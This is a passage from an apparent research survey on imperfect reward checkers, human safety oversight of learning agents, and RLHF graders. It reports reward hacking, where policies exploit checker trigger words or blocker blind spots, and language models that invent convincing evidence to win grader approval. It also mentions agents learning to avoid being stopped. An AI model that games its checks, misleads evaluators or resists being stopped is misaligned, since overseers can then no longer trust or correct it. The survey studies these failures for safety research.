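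The test itself is also in some doubt. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree about how much this explains the gain from random rewards. If a model tolerates 40% flips on familiar problems, that is only weak evidence that it would do so on unfamiliar ones.

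### Flipping single verdicts or whole groups

Lv and colleagues reversed all the verdicts on a question together because they expected scattered flips to do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that scattered flips did more harm than grouped ones. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. Its best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when they reversed all the verdicts on a problem together at a rate of 10%, and 0.864 when they reversed individual verdicts at the same rate. The last score comes from only two runs.

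Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. At a 10% rate, nine groups push the policy the right way for each one that pushes it the wrong way, so on average 80% of the signal remains. Individual flips can give equally correct answers different advantages. If all eight answers in a group are correct, each gets an advantage of zero, whether the checker makes no errors or reverses the whole group. If the checker wrongly rejects just one, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. All-correct groups become common once a model solves most of its problems, which may be why scattered errors do more harm here.

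In the latest results, scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean runs when up to 20% of groups were reversed and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of misses and false alarms, but their method could not show which is worse because it applied each error to the whole group at once. A false alarm without a miss set every score in the group to 0, and a miss without a false alarm set every score to 1. In both cases, the model had no differences in score to learn from. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising designers to avoid misses first, but Plesner and colleagues write in the revised version that their comparison cannot support a general preference.

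The harm from random flips also depends on training conditions. Gupta and Joshi report that flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments with a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and no limit on the size of individual updates. In a short test, restoring that limit recovered about six points. These results fit the theory's prediction that a KL penalty turns a delay into a lasting loss, but the experiments did not isolate the penalty's effect.

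### How often real checkers err

Checkers that compare answers with a key err mostly by raising false alarms, because a correct answer can take a form the checker does not recognize. Gupta and Joshi report average false-alarm rates of 7 to 14% for rule-based checkers in mathematics and 42 to 65% for general science questions, while nearly everything the mathematics checkers accepted was correct. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the key.

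Unit tests tend to miss faulty programs, since a handful of tests can't cover every way a program may fail. On the basic Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, about half of those programs were correct, so the larger set had wrongly rejected them. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. When a language model writes the tests, they can instead reject correct code. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

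Language models that act as judges are usually, but not always, biased towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi report both error rates for three checkers, so *J* can be calculated for each.

| Checker | False alarms | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model, on sets with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

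All three values are far above zero. If the errors were random, a policy would eventually learn the task from any of these checkers, and training with the judge would take perhaps twice as long as training with a perfect checker. But a judge's misses often follow a pattern that a policy can exploit.

The answer key can also be wrong, and its mistakes are not random either. In 2026 experiments summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model had produced, so the checker rewarded the model's own typical mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were supposed to be wrong, though 16.4% of those turned out to be correct. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) also disputes the claim that this kind of training is robust to bad data, including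 an earlier finding that training on entirely incorrect answers reduced performance by only 5%.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues tested checker errors that follow a pattern. They trained models to add long decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and added rules that made the checker err whenever an answer had a certain feature, or *trigger*. The table shows the percentage of new sums that two models solved at the first attempt after training.

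| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common piece of formatting | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
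| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The results with random errors only partly support the theory's prediction about the last stretch. OLMo, which solved over 90% of the sums after clean training, lost more from false alarms than from misses, but Qwen lost slightly more from misses.

Patterned false alarms delayed learning. The models stopped using the formatting that the checker rejected and then learned normally. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English, and so began with a false-alarm rate near 100%, did not stop them from learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. A model can escape a false alarm this way only if the checker would accept another answer. If a checker rejects everything on some topic, the model learns nothing about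 that topic.

When the checker's misses followed a pattern, training plateaued or collapsed. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, the models learned to give close answers, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed. Once every answer in a group scored 1, the advantages were all zero and learning stalled. Accepting wrong answers that began with a polite word had a similar effect, because the models learned to begin with that word and otherwise worked through the sum as before.

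When the trigger was the programming word, the models began to write code and then state an arbitrary number as its result. The equation built on *J* does not allow for this collapse, since the checker still accepted every correct answer, so *J* was one minus the miss rate and never fell below zero. The theory fails because it treats all wrong answers alike. At the start, the models were right about one time in five, so an answer without the trigger passed about that often, while an answer with it always passed. Training therefore favoured the trigger and the habits that came with it. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger, the checker could no longer reward correct answers more than wrong ones.

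### When a trigger takes over

The polite word and the programming word had the same effect on the checker but very different effects on the models. Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to two properties measurable before training: how often the trigger already appears in the model's answers, and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average. They measure the second by *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers with the trigger would get from a perfect checker.

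Each of about 60 training runs tested a different three-word phrase as a trigger. At the start of training, each phrase appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's answers.

| Phrase's initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, such as a step in an addition. The model used them more and more but kept solving the sums, so its reward levelled off. Answers containing either of the other two phrases are worse than average, by almost the same amount. The model stopped using the rarer one as it learned to solve the sums without it. It used the more common one increasingly often, and ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. A bad trigger has to spread before the model becomes good enough at the task to earn its reward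 by solving it, so a trigger that is common from the start is more likely to spread in time.

The outcome thus depends on the model being trained as well as the checker. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, it never produced the programming word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The outcome also depends on how reliably the word fools the checker. When it did so only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

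In one comparison, models did worse when trained against a checker that made fewer misses at the start. The researchers had halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The models apparently did worse because they learned from the reward to guess consistently too high or too low.

These experiments use one arithmetic task and artificial triggers. The main results also held with other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested how well frequency and conditional advantage would predict the outcome for a real judge, whose triggers are not known in advance.

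### Collapse with real judges

Real judges also have triggers, and policies have found them unaided. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's answers shrank to the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and this behaviour became established within about 170 steps. In a third case, the judge's reward and the true reward diverged only around step 450, so the problem would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

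Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean feedback. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so their false-alarm rates did not predict the decline. The smaller judge was wrong more often when it accepted a program, but each judge was graded on the output of the policy it had trained. With only one run per judge, the comparison does not show which of the smaller judge's faults hurt the policy.

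Misses in real checkers are not always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi report that weak unit tests for basic Python problems raised a policy's training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong programs that happen to pass three tests may have little in common, which would leave the policy no single habit to learn.

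A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how well it will work in training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it began, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet a checker far more accurate than the standard rules added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. Fixed sets contain few of the answers that a policy will produce as it is trained to maximize reward, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the policy's own output both early and late in training.

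### Corrections that use known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows both rates, simple algebra removes the bias. Replace each reward *r* with

*r*′ = (*r* − *m*) / *J*

With 10% false alarms and 30% misses, *J* is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the corrected reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. Correct and wrong answers then average the same rewards that a perfect checker would give them. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A wrong answer passes 30% of the time, so it averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

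This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, which leaves the advantages unchanged. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the correction recovers the signal an error-free checker would give in a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and adds a second adjustment for the standard version. In tests with artificial and real errors, the method produced gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in code.

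The correction mainly enlarges the weakened signal, which Egashira and colleagues liken to changing the learning rate. It can't recover information missing from the checker's feedback. Enlarging the signal helps when training time is limited or a KL penalty counteracts it, but it also magnifies chance variation by the same factor, which is 10 when *J* is 0.1.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes a "backward" correction of this kind and a "forward" correction that needs only the false-alarm rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model for a second opinion. When false alarms were tied to an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to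 2.8 points.

Both methods assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. When the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Neither method has been tested on misses that a policy can exploit, and the algebra suggests that both would probably work poorly. A miss rate measured before training is out of date once the policy finds the trigger. If the miss rate then approaches 100% while false alarms stay rare, *J* approaches zero, and dividing by it produces mostly noise.

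If a model can exploit a checker's misses, the checker itself needs to change. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on strings known to fool it. Average misses during training fell from 655 to 42 per run, and none of the runs collapsed in the way eight had before. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect checker at some training steps. When they used it at one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger that made the faulty checker accept an answer, but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then passed everything, so the models could learn only from the perfect checker's feedback.

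## A human overseer who blocks a learning agent, and the classifier that replaces him or her

In most of the checker experiments, researchers chose the errors. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reported the first full test in which people supplied the danger labels for a reinforcement-learning agent and made their own mistakes. The goal was for the agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, defined as an action the overseer would not accept even at the start of training.

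### From a person to a classifier

In human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a person watches a slowed-down video game and sees each of the agent's moves before it takes effect. If a move would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one. The agent then receives a penalty instead of the game's reward, so the person's decision both blocks the move and trains the agent.

After about four and a half hours, Saunders and colleagues train an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then oversees the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Since a miss lets a catastrophe happen and a false alarm usually loses only a move, they choose a threshold that should let no catastrophe through. They can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker blocks far too many actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

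In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it meant shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. A different move at the last moment prevents any of these, so the overseers (two of the researchers) didn't need to be skilled at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when no single move looks dangerous.

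### Where the Blocker worked and where it failed

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues paired it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

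In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them. The game offers many ways to die, and an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the unfamiliar second level.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed this, presumably because that position looked unlike the others on the screen. As in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words, the agent could produce the missed situation at will and earned reward for doing so, but here nobody had planted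 the weakness.

Saunders and colleagues then looked for mistakes in the human labels on the 20,000 frames used to train this Blocker. Correcting them took 20 minutes, less than a tenth of the time spent on the original labelling. After they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Part of the improvement may be due to the retraining itself, since they did not compare it with a Blocker retrained on the old labels.

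They found mistakes by reviewing episodes and checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. The second check can catch isolated mistakes, because a classifier trained on mostly correct labels will often contradict a wrong one. It is less likely to catch a mistake that the overseers made consistently, because the classifier would have learned to make it too.

### Why penalties alone did not work

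Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that, once the human stopped blocking its actions, received penalties for catastrophes but was free to cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe outweighed all the reward the agent could earn in an episode. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it kept causing them in all three games.

In Pong, the likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties. Updates that improve its play elsewhere can then change what it does near the zone, and it has to enter the zone again to relearn to avoid it.

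To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent under the Blocker's protection tried to enter the zone. While learning, the agent made 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes, or 7.9 if it always chose the move it rated highest. With learning switched off, these rates were 0.3 and 0, respectively. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

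An agent can forget in this way even if every danger label is correct. Training alone may therefore fail to keep the agent safe, even with an accurate oracle. Using the oracle's verdicts to block actions still protects against dangers the agent has forgotten.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

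In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted one catastrophe per 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples to learn one simple rule. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours. The total was this low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, the same calculation would give 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching or more than 300 eight-hour shifts.

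The safer the agent, then, the more observations a person must label to train the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest collecting catastrophes early from an agent that explores aggressively, or from one trained in a simulator to seek them out. A person would then have fewer safe observations to label, but a Blocker trained on an unskilled agent's mistakes may not recognize a skilled agent's strategies, as happened in Road Runner.

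Calling the overseer only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory also saves labour. SABRE, the algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, saves labels in a similar way and doesn't need anyone to watch live. But if a person watches only when called, the mechanism that triggers the call becomes an oracle too, and its misses leave the agent unsupervised.

### Learning where an agent is blind

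An agent that can't perceive a danger may not know that it needs help. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the agent can't tell when it must pull over for an ambulance and when it should drive on. The paper defines a blind spot as a situation, as the agent perceives it, that corresponds to at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable.

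In one study, researchers trained a classifier to predict an agent's blind spots from an oracle's feedback. This feedback can mislead in two ways. If the agent can't tell whether a road has an ambulance on it, a "safe" label may come from a time when there was none, so even many safe labels don't prove that the situation is safe. And if the agent learns by watching demonstrations, it treats every difference between the oracle's action and its own as a warning, which produces false alarms when both actions are acceptable.

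Before training the classifier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated the error rates with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. The algorithm starts by averaging the labels for each situation, uses the averages to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong, revises its estimates of the true labels, and repeats until the estimates converge. When the oracle judged the agent's own actions, the researchers could set the false-alarm rate to zero in advance.

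They tested the method in a version of the game Flappy Bird in which the agent can't tell copper pipes from steel ones and must fly low near certain copper pipes. The oracle was a program rather than a person. The table shows the results with a lenient oracle, which objects only to serious mistakes.

| How the agent learned when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −316 | 0% |
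| Demonstrations, with every difference treated as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with each difference checked by the oracle | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections of the agent's own flight | −125 | 14% |
| It always asks | 13 | 100% |

Checking the differences removed the false alarms, which had made the agent more cautious, and left it worse off than if it had never asked for help. The demonstrator flew low from the start, and at those early points the oracle accepted the agent's preference for flying higher. The agent therefore learned that these situations were safe, did not ask for help and flew high into danger that the demonstrations never came near. Corrections worked better because they came from places the agent would visit, but an agent trained on them still did far worse than one that always asked for help.

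### Agents that ask too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. They trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent had learned to run right rather than to collect the coin, so it often jumped over the coin. The helper was a second agent trained on the new levels. They tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels.

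The agent did better when it could ask for help if it was unsure of its next move. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better with the same number of requests. Asking when a detector flagged unusual images or internal activations worked no better than asking at random.

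To find out how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to call the helper. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller that received the game's images called the helper 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called more often when the coin was absent, and tended to call near ledges. Trinh and colleagues therefore suspected that the agent's internal activations do not represent the coin, because during training it could earn its reward just by running right. A monitor that relies on an agent's internal state may therefore miss dangers that the agent never learned to detect.

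### What the proofs assume about the helper

Theorists have studied how few questions an agent can ask and still avoid irreparable harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor.

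They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can learn nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. With the proof's steepness constant set to 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over the million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000.

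The prospects are better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions. Before taking an action, it compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action, and asks the mentor if none is close enough. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks and its added risk compared with the mentor both shrink towards zero.

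*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. Its bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is a question on about 3% of steps if *n* is 1, but on 53% if *n* is 10.

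These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the helper:

- The mentor is available at every step and answers before the agent acts.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same situation always gets the same answer, and the agent knows the family of policies to which it belongs.
- An answer remains nearly as good in similar situations. The agent must also be able to measure similarity perfectly, which the CoinRun agent could not do.

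The mentor need not be perfect, but the proofs compare the agent's performance with the mentor's. If the mentor regularly approves a dangerous action, an agent that copies the mistake still meets the guarantee. For high-stakes uses, Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe. According to their summary, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually outperform its mentor, but the proof assumes that the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one.

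Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no helper and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Their algorithm acts only in fairly familiar situations where the evidence has not shown that acting is harmful. This works only if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a parked cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find out when acting would help.

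### Human helpers in robot training

People do not behave like the mentor in these proofs. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two robot operators 100 videos of failed tasks, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

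Many training methods penalize the robot for the step just before a person takes over. If the person reacts late, the penalty falls on a later, perhaps harmless step instead of the dangerous one, so one slow reaction can cause both a miss and a false alarm.

GAINS handles this uncertainty by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action, rather than just the average, and choosing actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. In a simulated box-arranging task, it succeeded 94% of the time, 44 points more than an earlier method that also learns from interventions. Without this cautious way of choosing actions, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations during training rose by an average of 28. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how consistent the operators were, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from tolerating badly timed interventions.

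*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the interventions with a trained controller that decides when a robot arm should follow its own policy, return to a demonstrated path or run a scripted routine. The controller also regularly tests the robot without assistance, so that it can hand back control as the robot improves. Across five real tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method that relies on a person's corrections. Average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for that method.

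Automated help of this kind does not replace the human safety oracle, because a person could still take over in an emergency. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that people's total oversight work can grow even as takeovers become rarer, because they spend more time on demonstrations, audits and maintaining the automatic checkers. It also warns that an agent rewarded for finishing its task may learn to avoid being stopped.

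## Human graders and the reward models trained on their judgements

The overseers in Pong could see at a glance whether the paddle was too low, but someone grading a language model's answer about a long story often can't tell in the time available whether it is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such judgements train a reward model, a policy learns from the reward model's scores, and people then judge the policy's answers. If people make the same kinds of mistakes both times they judge, their approval can rise while the answers get no better.

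### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with reliable answer keys. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

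They trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on the same task and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their graders, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

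People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Misses: wrong answers that graders passed | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
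|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in every setting, but the share of correct answers barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that this share fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Misses, the wrong answers that graders passed, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the published figures are written as percentages. In each task, this was a relative increase of about 60%.

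With the general reward model, about half the reading answers were correct both before and after training, so the graders' Youden's J is roughly one minus twice their error rate. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, which means that after training the graders could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With the task-specific reward model, graders were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

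### Why the graders passed wrong answers

Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so readers with three minutes had to rely partly on the model's argument and quotations. The programmers knew Python but tried only a few simple inputs, and a program that fails only on large or unusual inputs passes such tests. These limits can explain why graders missed errors but not the increase, because the time limits and the graders' skills were the same for both sets of answers. The graders didn't try less hard either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

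The difference came from the model's answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other, or invented evidence irrelevant to its answer. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a grader cited them as a reason to agree.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so graders stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests instead. One of its programs passed all the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

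As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer keys. Correctness rose, and misses increased far less than with the faulty rewards. The study did not vary the time limit or the graders' expertise, so it can't show how much graders would have improved with more time or expertise.

### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model in training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but no story. Under these conditions, the policy usually can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't identify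 correct answers, which leaves little to reward except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original drop in accuracy.

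Wen's team told the critics that limited information was part of the design, since human graders can't check everything either. But the published paper presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these restrictions. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

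The human results are still good evidence that people judge badly when a policy has learned to persuade them, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. The corrected run suggests that correct answers can receive higher reward than answers that only sound correct, provided that the policy can find them and the reward model can check them.

Other work has found approval and misleading language rising together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

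### Mistakes and differences in values

Wen and colleagues could count mistakes because they had an answer key. Most safety labels have no key, so researchers have to measure how well raters agree instead. They often report agreement as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are both 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one set of preference labels and 24% in another, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. Agreement on safety is about as low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for DICES, in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. In *DisaBench* (2026), raters judging whether a model's answers were harmful to disabled people had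 an average kappa of 0.31.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the causes of disagreement in DICES. They trained a small, readable model of each rater's labelling habits and compared it with a model of the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this mistake.

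Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. They understood the task, but the labelling policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. Judgements also differed between groups of raters. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied with friendly talk about nature, Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

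One way to tell a mistake from a difference in values is to ask whether the rater would change the verdict after rereading the instructions and checking the facts. If a well-informed rater would stand by it, more checking won't produce a single correct label. Much preference disagreement seems to be of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of disputed pairs, length was a factor in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

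Some human ratings don't reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score of 100, then gave a reworded version 0. Inattention explains only part of this, because raters who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves.

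These errors don't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether consistent raters are closer to the truth, but if they are, the inconsistent ones mostly add misses.

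Asking graders to explain their verdicts is a weak safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two answers. The experiment then secretly presented the other answer as their choice and asked for their reasons. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of 200 trials.

### How wrong labels change a reward model

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that every answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

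P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one the grader prefers. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%. Training adjusts the scores to make the graders' recorded choices as probable as possible.

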